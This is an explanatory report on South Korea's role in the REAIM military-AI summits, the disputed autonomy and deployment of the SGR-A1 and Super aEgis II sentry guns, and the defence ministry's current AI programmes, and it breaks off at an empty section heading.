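# South Korea's military AI programmes and its credibility as a leader of the REAIM summits

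## What is REAIM, and what did South Korea's defence ministry do in it?

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea founded it and co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea's foreign ministry and Ministry of National Defense organised the second in Seoul in September 2024. Spain hosted the third and most recent in A Coruña in February 2026, and South Korea endorsed its outcome document. South Korea is also known abroad for an armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, and its defence ministry develops and buys military AI, so the country has a stake in both the proposed rules and the weapons they would cover.

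Governments have held talks on lethal autonomous weapons since 2016, years before REAIM, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence, manage supplies and train soldiers. According to the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025), the Dutch and the Koreans wanted a broader conversation than the CCW talks. REAIM is a 1.5-track forum, where ministers and officials attend alongside companies, academics, international organisations and civil society groups.

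Each REAIM summit ends with a declaration that governments can endorse but that is not legally binding. States do not ratify it, and there are no inspectors or penalties for ignoring it. The Seoul text is written as an invitation to "all stakeholders", including companies and universities, which could not become parties to a treaty on warfare. A government that endorses a declaration mostly risks its reputation. Endorsements still have some value as a signal, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) treats them as an indicator of how far states will accept limits on military AI.

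### Autonomous weapons and degrees of human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its primer *Frequently asked questions*, defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. According to a longer ICRC paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the weapon strikes when information its sensors collect from the surroundings fits a generalised "target profile". The person who activated the weapon does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will come.

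AI decision-support systems differ in that a person still decides whether to act. They process large amounts of data and advise a commander, for instance by suggesting targets. The ICRC worries about them as well, because people can rely too heavily on the software's recommendations. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds still formally makes the decision but exercises little judgement.

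Specialists sort weapons by how much a person has to do before one fires:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person gives the command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the weapon fires by itself and nobody supervises it in real time.

Like the last of these, a weapon with a human on the loop meets the ICRC definition of an autonomous weapon, because it attacks unless the supervisor intervenes.

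States in the CCW talks have been working towards similar language. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, describes a weapon that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in at any of those stages. Under that draft, a weapon still qualifies if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The group adopted a final report containing a definition by consensus on 4 September 2026. The December wording may have changed by then, because Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had pushed through late changes, some of them fundamental, according to the United Nations' transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

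### The defence ministry's part in Seoul

South Korea was the junior partner at the first summit, on 15 and 16 February 2023, at least in that the Dutch provided the venue. It organised the Seoul summit itself, and its foreign ministry led the preparations. Ambassador Lee Won Ik headed the ministry's preparatory team and chaired an interagency meeting on 3 June 2024 to review progress. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) lists who attended: the defence ministry as co-host, the army, navy and air force, the data-protection commission, and two defence research bodies. These were the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, which studies policy, and the Agency for Defense Development, which develops weapons.

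Officials at that meeting agreed to run REAIM together with two other events the defence ministry was hosting that week, for the sake of "synergy". These were a meeting of defence ministers from the countries of the UN Command (the multinational command that dates from the Korean War) on 10 September and the Seoul Defense Dialogue on 11 and 12 September. The arrangement probably helped attendance, as a defence minister could attend several events in one trip. The Dutch minister, Ruben Brekelmans, came for both REAIM and the UN Command meeting.

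South Korea's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, spoke twice at the 2024 REAIM summit. On 9 September he gave the welcoming remarks, calling military AI a "double-edged sword" that improves what armed forces can do but could have severe consequences if misused. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul gave the opening remarks, which put more weight on norms and human dignity, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024). The next day Cho chaired the ministerial roundtable, attended by representatives of more than 90 states, where Kim gave a keynote. The foreign ministry's summary, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), mentions the keynote but not its contents, although the speech was the defence ministry's most prominent chance to explain how it meant to apply the principles to its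 own forces.

The rest of Kim's programme was ordinary defence diplomacy. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense's *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024) describes separate meetings with Brekelmans and with Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen. Kim discussed bilateral security and defence industry cooperation with Brekelmans, and expanding defence cooperation with Ng. Kim and Cho also toured the booths of the Agency for Defense Development and watched a demonstration of autonomous robotic exploration. Korean companies exhibited in the hotel lobby on both days, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs said they used the exhibition to promote their products to foreign visitors.

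The defence ministry's work as co-organiser is well documented, but it is much harder to establish who wrote the outcome document. In their accounts of the summit, the two ministries do not name a drafter or attribute any paragraph to the defence side. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research advised successive host states, according to UNIDIR (2026), so outsiders had some part in the process. The three plenary sessions dealt with international peace and security, the implementation of responsible AI, and future governance, and the document has three parts on the same themes. The planners of the programme and the text evidently worked from one outline, but this is little evidence of the defence ministry's influence on the wording.

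### What the Blueprint asks of states

The twenty-paragraph Blueprint for Action, adopted at the close of the Seoul summit, is firmest on law (REAIM, 2024). States affirm that how they develop, deploy and use military AI is subject to international law, including the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) where these apply. The Blueprint is nearly as firm that humans remain accountable for the use and effects of military AI and can never transfer that accountability to machines, so an army could not escape responsibility for a wrongful strike by blaming its software.

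The Blueprint's paragraph on human control is looser. It calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, but does not define "appropriate". It does not require a human in the loop, so a government could endorse the Blueprint and field a weapon that fires by itself under supervision without contradicting the text.

States commit to "engaging in further discussions" and promoting dialogue on measures for responsible AI, which include rigorous testing and evaluation protocols, national oversight and continuous monitoring. They do not commit to testing their systems. The text encourages legal reviews, but its language on risk assessment is weaker. The preamble includes only a general remark that risks "need to be identified, assessed and addressed", and a later paragraph encourages "appropriate risk reduction measures", but no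 paragraph calls on states to assess a given system before deploying it. At the ministerial dialogue, the Dutch minister, Brekelmans, went further and called for thorough risk assessments by teams of AI experts and military personnel, as Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reported.

The Blueprint describes human control and involvement as "especially crucial" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to extend this beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice a leader would rely on. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by agreeing.

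In another paragraph, states stress that work on responsible AI can run in parallel with research, development and experimentation and does not hamper them. This wording is convenient for South Korea's defence ministry, which has AI programmes of its own, whether or not the ministry proposed it.

Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine. The foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 senior figures. Daum News describes the 38 as ministerial-level, while Asia Business Daily's *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans* (2024) describes them as ministers and vice-ministers. A Chinese government delegation attended the ministerial dialogue, but China then declined to endorse the Blueprint.

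### From Seoul to the United Nations

South Korea had promised to take the discussion to the UN General Assembly, and within weeks it and the Netherlands led a resolution there on AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security. Kenya, a co-host in Seoul, joined the core group behind it. The First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, approved the resolution by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly then adopted it as Resolution 79/239.

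That is far more than REAIM has ever attracted, though governments also took on less by voting for the resolution. It encouraged them to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, and led to a report in which the UN Secretary-General collected the views of states and others. A second Dutch–Korean resolution, 80/58, followed in 2025 and set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States, which had not voted against the first resolution, voted against the second, as did Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

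The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, Harjani (2026) finds that neither the exchanges nor the Secretary-General's report has yet produced specific points of agreement. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute essay *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), the First Committee adopted a resolution on 30 October 2026 that mandates structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, where states are due to discuss what outcome they want. South Korea and the Netherlands can fairly claim to have put military AI on the Assembly's agenda, but this has not yet led to rules.

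### A Coruña and the next summit

The third summit, on 4 and 5 February 2026, was meant to move from principles to practice. Its outcome document, Pathways to Action, is more specific than the Blueprint. It invites states to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, test systems for defined uses, and keep audit trails. It also encourages each government to name a responsible official, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. Risk assessment before deployment now has its own paragraph, which asks states only to "consider" it.

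Fewer governments were willing to sign.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | nearly 60 | endorsed | endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | endorsed | did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 by July 2026 | did not endorse | did not endorse |

The closing figure comes from Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, which put attendance at 85 countries. Five more had joined by late February. Harjani counted 45 in July, and 45 names, South Korea's among them, appear on the official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. (The Reuters report has China staying out of the 2023 text as well. RSIS, which follows the summits closely, has it endorsing, and is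 probably right.)

Sources give three explanations for the drop. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. RSIS adds that the summit took place months late and lost momentum. All three could be true, but Afina's is the most awkward for REAIM, which planned to become more concrete with each summit.

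The Pathways also dropped all mention of nuclear weapons. RSIS finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That can't fully explain the omission, since the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan had all accepted the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024. But according to UN records, the United States, France and the United Kingdom voted in 2025 against a separate General Assembly resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. They may have become less willing to accept such language, or may never have been willing to accept anything stronger than the Blueprint's mild wording.

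The older talks on autonomous weapons, held under the CCW, have not produced a treaty that would make REAIM redundant. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on the expert group's text, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards treaty negotiations. In November, the CCW's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. REAIM avoids this problem because states that dislike a text can leave their names off it.

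On 19 June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, and promised to focus on turning commitments into practical action (*Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027*, Kenya's Ministry of Defence, 2026). Harjani would go further and stop treating a new declaration as the main goal. Working groups could instead write guidelines on particular technical problems, alongside a permanent dialogue with companies and more training for states with little military AI expertise.

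## Could the SGR-A1 sentry fire by itself, and did it guard the DMZ?

The SGR-A1 is a stationary robot with cameras and a machine gun. South Korea developed it to watch the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about 250 km long and 4 km wide between it and North Korea. The army tested the sentry at the border in 2010, but there is little evidence that it stayed there. There is also little evidence that it can kill on its own, and both the manufacturer and a military spokesman said that a person had to decide to fire. People abroad still often describe it as a machine that can kill on its own and already guards the border, and Korea Peace Now's campaign factsheet *Killer Robots and South Korea* (2020) presents both claims as fact.

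### The machine

The government began funding the project in 2003. Samsung Techwin, then a Samsung subsidiary and now Hanwha Aerospace, developed the robot with Korea University and had prototypes by 2006. Tom's Hardware, in *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ*, reported that the robot would free conscripts for other work. South Korea had good reason to want this. Its birth rate was falling, and it had 655,000 troops against North Korea's 1.2 million, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010).

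The Register (2007) reported that the gun was a Daewoo K3, a light machine gun modelled on the Belgian Minimi. The robot the army tested in 2010 could also fire a 40 mm automatic grenade launcher. Samsung marketed the robot as the SGR-1, and many reports use that name. Samsung Techwin's sales brochure, *Samsung SGR Series*, lists weapons as an optional extra, and its suggested sites include airports, power plants and pipelines as well as borders.

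Published figures for the SGR-A1's range and price vary. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) gives a detection range of up to two miles (3.2 km) by day and one mile at night, and a gun range of 800 metres. The Tribune-Review's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* (May 2013) gives a sensor range of two and a half miles. Crane, in *Samsung Developing Armed Sentry Robot for Security Missions*, expected a price of about $200,000, while IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* gives about £200,000. Agence France-Presse reported that the unit in the 2010 trial cost 400 million won ($330,000). That unit combined two robots, according to a defence ministry spokesman, which may explain the higher price.

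### From detection to firing

The robot scans a wide area for people with a low-light camera and a thermal camera. Its software can tell humans from animals and other objects, according to Kumagai (2007) in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*. When the robot finds someone, a second set of cameras follows that person and a laser measures the distance, while the first set keeps searching. The operator can pick the target to track or leave the choice to the software.

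The robot also alerts a command centre, where an operator can watch the intruder on video and talk to them over an audio link. According to DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots*, the robot automatically challenges intruders at ten metres, using voice recognition to check for an access code. An intruder who can't give the code may face an alarm, rubber bullets or the machine gun. The Register, however, found no indication from Samsung that the robot could give a warning before opening fire. The code was probably for South Korean soldiers returning to their post, since the gun has a range of 800 metres and there would be little reason to let an attacker come within ten.

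The software can also recognise surrender, for instance when someone drops their weapon and raises their hands. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of the robot in a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier".

All of this can run automatically, and the dispute is about the final step, firing. With a human in the loop, the operator could order the robot to fire after failing to identify an intruder by audio or video, according to Agence France-Presse, which cited the Yonhap news agency. That is a low bar for lethal force, even when a person decides. With a human on the loop, an operator who saw a deserter slowly raising his hands would have to notice that the robot was about to fire and stop it in time. With a human out of the loop, only the surrender-recognition software would protect the deserter.

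### The dispute over autonomy

The most explicit claim that the SGR-A1 could fire by itself is in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a California Polytechnic State University report by Lin, Abney and Bekey for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research. They wrote that a soldier could fire the gun manually or the robot could fire it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Their short passage on the SGR-A1, part of a broad survey of military robots, cites no source.

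Velez-Green, then an intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also infers that the robot can decide to shoot from a 2007 remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team that built it. Yoo said that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green may be right, but Yoo could equally have been explaining why his team made the robot wait for an order. Velez-Green lists several news outlets, a journal and the roboticist Ronald Arkin as agreeing that the sentry has an autonomous function, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if they relied on one another. Velez-Green concedes that "we cannot be sure".

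Samsung repeatedly denied that the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. In 2007 the company told Popular Science that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Alex Pazos, an engineering director at Samsung Techwin, also mentioned the key in the Tribune-Review article. In the same article, a South Korean military spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Kang Moon Ho, said that a soldier must decide whether to fire.

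These people were much closer to the machine than Lin and colleagues were, but they also had a motive to play down its autonomy. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, said the South Koreans had received "a lot of bad press" over killer robots on their border. Samsung wrote its sales brochure to win customers, not to answer critics, yet the brochure offers automatic tracking but only "remote operation" of the weapons, with an operator doing the shooting. Human Rights Watch had, if anything, the opposite motive, since it wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it called the sentry a "precursor" to them and said it fires "if a human grants the command".

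Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) reach the same conclusion in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They write that the robot reportedly can only alert an operator, who then takes control, and that each one needs at least two people, an operator and a commander. Their footnote for operator control cites an article about Israel's Sentry Tech, a similar gun on the Gaza border, so the study is weaker independent confirmation than it appears.

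A Samsung Electronics patent complicates the denials. *Automatic shooting mechanism and robot having the same*, first filed in South Korea in March 2006, describes a robot in which one electromagnetic actuator releases a gun's safety catch and another pushes the trigger. Either a user or "a predetermined control mechanism" can switch on the power that fires the gun, and the robot can shoot at an enemy "according to a predetermined control algorithm". The patent's description does not mention the SGR-A1, and companies often patent things they never build. Still, it shows that Samsung's engineers had considered a sentry that fires without an order.

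The patent also describes a single actuator that pulls the trigger whether the signal comes from a soldier or from software, so the difference between the two could be small. Experts suggested to the Tribune-Review that an operator could hack the SGR-A1 to let it make its own lethal decisions. Samsung's denials are probably true of the robots it supplied, but they are less reassuring about how an army could have modified them.

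### Was it ever on the DMZ?

In July 2010 a defence ministry spokesman confirmed that the military "has been testing such robots along the border", Agence France-Presse reported. Yonhap reported that the army had installed the unit in June at a guard post in the central section of the DMZ. If the trial succeeded, robots would go to guard posts along the whole zone after the end of the year, according to Army Technology. Rabiroff's *Machine-gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ* (2010), in the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes, reported that the operators worked in a command centre near the robots, just outside the zone's southern boundary. Officials would not tell the newspaper how many robots there were or exactly where they were.

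Boulanin and Verbruggen disagree, saying that the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the DMZ, "so these systems have never been fielded" there. They also say that the army tried the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan instead, and had retired it by the time they wrote. Their argument about the DMZ is weak, because a legal prohibition does not show that the army complied with it, and Yonhap had reported the robot at a guard post inside the zone. For the trials abroad, they cite two press articles, one of which is the Stars and Stripes report of robots on the DMZ. South Korea may well have tried the robot in both countries, but these articles are poor evidence of it.

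The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), also drawing on Yonhap, places the guard post "on the southern side" of the zone, and the ministry said only "along the border". Reporters may have used "DMZ" loosely for the whole frontier. A border trial in 2010 is well established, but it is unclear which side of the boundary line the robot stood on.

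The evidence for a lasting deployment is much weaker. According to the military commentary site StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), an earlier year-long trial of sensors and armed robots ended in autumn 2007, and South Korea halted its plans because the sensors could not reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. In May 2013, more than two years after the second trial was due to end, Samsung was still only planning to put armed robots in the DMZ. Kang would not say how the military was using the robots, because that information was confidential.

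Velez-Green wrote in March 2015 that several units were reportedly operational. That July, Parkin called Samsung's turret "now-defunct" in the BBC Future article *Killer robots: the soldiers that never sleep* (2015). The army could have kept a few sentries in service without announcing it, but the plan to line the border with them does not seem to have gone ahead.

The story is still repeated, although the SGR-A1 itself is gone. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) reports that South Korea installed unmanned gun towers along the DMZ sixteen years earlier. Its wording is almost the same as that of a StrategyPage item (2011) about a different weapon, the Super aEgis II.

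### The sentry gun that was designed to fire alone

DODAAM, a company in the South Korean city of Daejeon, unveiled the Super aEgis II in 2010. It is more powerful than the SGR-A1, with a 12.7 mm machine gun that can stop a truck. It can supposedly detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night. "Our original version had an auto-firing system," Jungsuk Park, a senior research engineer at DODAAM, told Parkin. Park said that all the customers asked for safeguards because they worried the gun might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual input before it can shoot.

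Boulanin and Verbruggen instead describe the revised version as having three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop, and report that DODAAM says all current users have chosen to keep a human in the loop. They cite Parkin, whose article mentions the password and the manual input but no choice of modes. The difference matters because a customer who can select the mode could presumably switch the turret back to firing by itself. Park also did not rule out selling a turret without the safeguards. Park said DODAAM would advise a customer against it, "but they will ultimately decide what they want".

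DODAAM claimed in 2015 to have sold more than 30 units. Parkin lists three air bases in the United Arab Emirates, the royal palace in Abu Dhabi and an armoury in Qatar among the places that use them.

The gun's history on South Korea's own border is as unclear as the SGR-A1's. Parkin reports only "some tests" at the DMZ, while StrategyPage said South Korea was installing the turrets there in 2011, with human operators controlling fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the army never fielded them in the zone. According to DMZ War, DODAAM's vice-president, Park Sung-ho, told Reuters that the gun might be used along the DMZ in future, which suggests it was not already guarding the border.

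### Would an autonomous sentry prevent a war?

Velez-Green argues that a fixed border sentry makes war less likely. Leaders tend to start wars when they think they can win, so a stronger defence makes an attack less attractive. A robot would improve the defence even if it had to wait for an order to fire, because it does not get tired, bored or frightened as human guards do. Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that such weapons make war more likely, because a government that risks machines instead of soldiers has less to lose.

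On this view, a robot that can fire under supervision deters attackers even more. Several groups crossing at once could overwhelm an operator who has to approve every shot, and a sniper could escape before the operator gives approval. Seoul is only 35 miles (56 km) south of the DMZ, so South Korea's forces would have to hold off an attack until reinforcements arrived.

The argument is reasonable, but it fits the actual SGR-A1 poorly. It assumes that the robot spots intruders more reliably than soldiers do, but the robot reportedly failed at this in the 2007 trial. It also requires North Korea to believe that the sentry could fire by itself, which Samsung kept denying in public.

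The more serious objection is that the sensors cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Boulanin and Verbruggen say this of all three sentry guns they found, because the guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement. Velez-Green accepts the point but replies that the DMZ is a controlled environment with no civilians, and that most refugees from the North travel through China, Laos and Thailand. He says Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the robot to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. If it shot the wrong person, a supervisor could shut it down remotely or at the machine, though he admits that this might come too late for the first victims.

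Boulanin and Verbruggen report that lawyers and other specialists are similarly divided. Some think a gun that cannot distinguish civilians or judge proportionality would always be unlawful in fully autonomous mode. Others think it could be lawful in a place like the DMZ, where it is reasonable to assume no civilians are present.

The assumption that everyone who crosses the DMZ is an enemy is mostly right. But the sensors in the 2007 trial were supposed to detect refugees as well as troops, so the army evidently expected some refugees to cross. North Korean soldiers may also cross to defect, and a robot that treats everyone as an enemy would have to recognise their surrender correctly every time.

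## What military AI is South Korea building now?

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense is working on AI that watches the border, drones and robots that operate alongside soldiers, and software that advises commanders. Much of this is still being tested or planned. The ministry's main reasons are North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles and a shortage of manpower, according to its *Defense Innovation 4.0*. It also hopes that unmanned systems will reduce casualties in a war and that military research will help the wider economy.

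South Korea has about 450,000 troops, down from a reported 655,000 in 2010. The National AI Strategy Committee's *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026) projects a fall to 350,000 by 2040. Korea Pro's *Artificial intelligence takes center stage in South Korea’s defense strategy* (2024) reports that guarding the border alone took about 100,000 soldiers in 2024. In November 2025 Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, said that the decline in troop numbers made AI "no longer optional", according to the Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025).

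### Defense Innovation 4.0

In 2022, President Yoon Suk Yeol's government began Defense Innovation 4.0, the fourth major reform of the armed forces since 1988. The Ministry of National Defense divides it into five areas: countering North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, new military strategy, high-tech core forces, military structure and training, and research and procurement. For research and procurement, the ministry promised to buy weapons faster, give defence AI a legal basis and open a Defense AI Center in 2024.

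A central part of the reform is the "Kill Web". South Korea already had a "Kill Chain", a plan to strike North Korean missiles first if an attack seemed imminent. According to Korea Pro, the Kill Web adds AI to give commanders a fuller picture in real time and help them respond faster. The AI only supports decisions, but using it here is risky because a commander considering a pre-emptive strike has little time to question the software, and acting on a false warning could start a war.

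The ministry plans to introduce AI in three stages:

- Recognition: AI finds and identifies things for surveillance and early warning, for instance ships near the coast.
- Judgement: tanks, ships, aircraft and drone swarms become partly autonomous.
- Decision: AI advises commanders as a kind of "combat staff", and combat systems become fully autonomous.

The armed forces were still mostly at the recognition stage in 2024, though the ministry was already funding research on the other two.

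The decision stage matters most for human control, but the ministry's description of it is ambiguous. A "fully autonomous" combat vehicle might drive itself and find targets but wait for an order to fire, which would keep a human in the loop. If it also chose and attacked targets without an order, it would be an autonomous weapon. The AI combat staff would support human decisions, so the danger there is that people rely on it too much. The stages measure technical capability and do not specify how much autonomy people will allow.

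### Defence AX under President Lee

Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025. His government does not seem to have formally scrapped Defense Innovation 4.0, and the ministry's website still described it in June 2026. But the ministry now mostly talks about "defence AX" (AI transformation).

The plans have changed less than their name. In August 2025 the ministry was still planning two AI assistants, one to advise the minister and one for battlefield commanders, and manned-unmanned teaming, in which soldiers or crewed vehicles operate with drones or robots, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*. Vice Minister Lee Doohee gave the manpower shortage as a reason, much as Yoon's government had. The ministry had also put its AI work under a single office and opened the office's top job to outsiders. By November its plans also included AX-Sprint,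 a programme for turning AI applications into usable products quickly.

The National AI Strategy Committee's action plan, published in February 2026, covers 2026 to 2028, although some of its deadlines run to 2030. Seven of its 99 tasks are in the defence chapter. They deal with governance, procurement, data, officer training, security, the spread of AI through the forces, and arms exports. The main deadlines are:

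| Deadline | What the defence ministry is supposed to do |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Set up an office for a chief AI officer, propose a Defence AI Act and establish AX hubs |
| End of 2026 | Create a process for evaluating and certifying AI models, and start regular exercises in which testers attack its systems |
| End of 2027 | Develop a defence foundation model (a large general-purpose model) and a system for evaluating the security and reliability of defence AI |
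| End of 2029 | Build manned-unmanned systems for non-combat work |
| End of 2030 | Build manned-unmanned systems for combat, and update AI in weapons at least every six months |

Under the chapter's safety measures, the ministry is supposed to test the foundation model for quality and safety before using it, and to be able to return quickly to an earlier version if the model makes errors. The committee also wants protection against data poisoning, where an enemy corrupts the data a model learns from, and prompt injection, where an enemy hides instructions in the material the model reads.

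These measures deal with AI that malfunctions or that an enemy has tampered with, but don't address when a model that works properly should be allowed to select a target. None of the seven tasks is about ethics, and none of the recommendations requires a person to approve an attack. The chapter's opening vision mentions the "safety (responsibility)" of military AI, but as something to achieve through better security. In the task on officer training, the committee writes that combat systems operating with minimal human intervention are becoming a reality. It presents this as a reason to train more AI specialists and doesn't discuss whether such systems are desirable.

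The defence ministry could still get help with ethics from elsewhere in the government. Under a civilian task, the science ministry is to write national AI ethics principles and help other ministries with their own guidelines if they ask. The defence ministry does not have to ask, and the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law, exempts AI used only for defence.

The plan's emphasis on speed may also make safety harder to ensure. The committee complains that buying a weapon takes 10 to 20 years, while AI technology changes every 6 to 12 months. This is reasonable, since a model chosen at the start of such a programme would be badly out of date by the end. But an update can change how a model behaves, so the ministry would have to repeat at least some of its tests every six months.

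### The Defense AI Center and the Pangyo hub

The Defense AI Center opened in April 2024 at the state-run Agency for Defense Development in Daejeon. It began with about 110 civilian and military staff, according to The Korea Times' *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*. They work on manned-unmanned teaming and on AI that helps soldiers understand what is happening on the battlefield, and they adapt civilian AI for military use.

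It is hard to tell what the centre has produced since. In 2026 its host, the Agency for Defense Development, chose two companies, NC AI and Hyundai Rotem, to develop a simulator and modular robots for future battlefields, according to *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026). NC AI is to build a "world model", which lets a robot predict how its surroundings will change, and the simulator is meant to coordinate several unmanned systems at once. Lee does not say whether the Defense AI Center is involved.

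The Defense AI Center is easy to confuse with a robotics hub that the ministry opened on 12 October 2026 at Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) describes this hub, the first of five planned AX hubs. The headline is misleading because the same newspaper had reported the opening of the Defense AI Center two and a half years earlier. The hub opened more than three months after the action plan's deadline.

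The ministry runs the Pangyo hub with Ajou University. Researchers there will train humanoid and multi-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect hazardous chemicals. These are good uses for robots because the work is dangerous and does not involve choosing whom to kill.

Two of the other planned hubs will do work that is closer to decisions about using force. The Yongsan hub in central Seoul will use classified data to develop AI for command and control, and the Yangjae hub in southern Seoul will work on automated target recognition for the air force. Recognising a target is a separate step from attacking it, but a pilot who relies on the software may have no independent way to check its output. The Daejeon hub will study AI agents, and the Busan hub will study maritime logistics.

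Private companies are also competing to supply decision support. Naver, which runs South Korea's largest search engine, set up a defence AI team in June 2026. It wants its language model to combine battlefield data into intelligence "that commanders can act on", Lee reports. Naver also plans small data centres for frontline bases and ships, so the AI keeps working when the network fails. Lee does not report that the armed forces have adopted either.

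### AI at the border outposts

Border surveillance is the furthest along of these programmes. The army's 5th Division, which guards part of the DMZ, began moving to AI surveillance in 2022 and became a test site for it. According to Korea Pro, the division has reportedly installed cameras that travel along the fence on rails, radars that can see through foliage, and thermal devices that distinguish people from animals. In January 2024 the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which buys the country's weapons, said it would install a similar system along the eastern part of the border by the end of that year.

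Military authorities think a company of about 100 soldiers could then do the work of a battalion of about 500. Officials also say the technology is more accurate than human guards, and a policy study put its false-alarm rate at 1%. That could mean that 1% of alarms are false, or that the system wrongly raises the alarm for 1% of the animals and moving branches it sees, which could still mean many false alarms a day. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't show that the system catches most intruders, because a system that rarely raises the alarm will have few false alarms. Missed intruders were the reported problem in the 2007 border trial that included armed robots.

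The AI in these accounts detects people and alerts soldiers, and Korea Pro does not describe any weapon connected to it. Soldiers therefore seem to decide whether to fire, as the SGR-A1's manufacturer said they did with that system. Shin Seung-ki of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses told Korea Pro that the system could complement human guards and reduce errors caused by fatigue. Shin and another analyst, Yang Uk, expect AI to spread later to drones and missiles and allow more autonomous operations. Choi Gi-il, a professor at Sangji University, said that people must keep a role in critical decisions, particularly in combat.

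### Manned-unmanned teaming

Manned-unmanned teaming is at an earlier stage. Korea Aerospace Industries exhibited an "AI pilot" for unmanned aircraft in connection with the 2024 REAIM summit, and the ministry discussed plans for demonstrations in 2025, but combat versions are not due until the end of 2030 under the action plan. Robots that find and remove explosives may reach soldiers sooner, because the government has asked for 169.9 billion won for them in 2027.

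The name means only that people and machines operate together, though it suggests that a person stays in control. A soldier could approve every shot, or set a task for several robots and leave them to carry it out. The ministry's older roadmap began with remote control and ended with full autonomy. The newer action plan sets dates for building the systems but does not specify whether a person or a machine would fire.

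### More than 20,000 cheap drones

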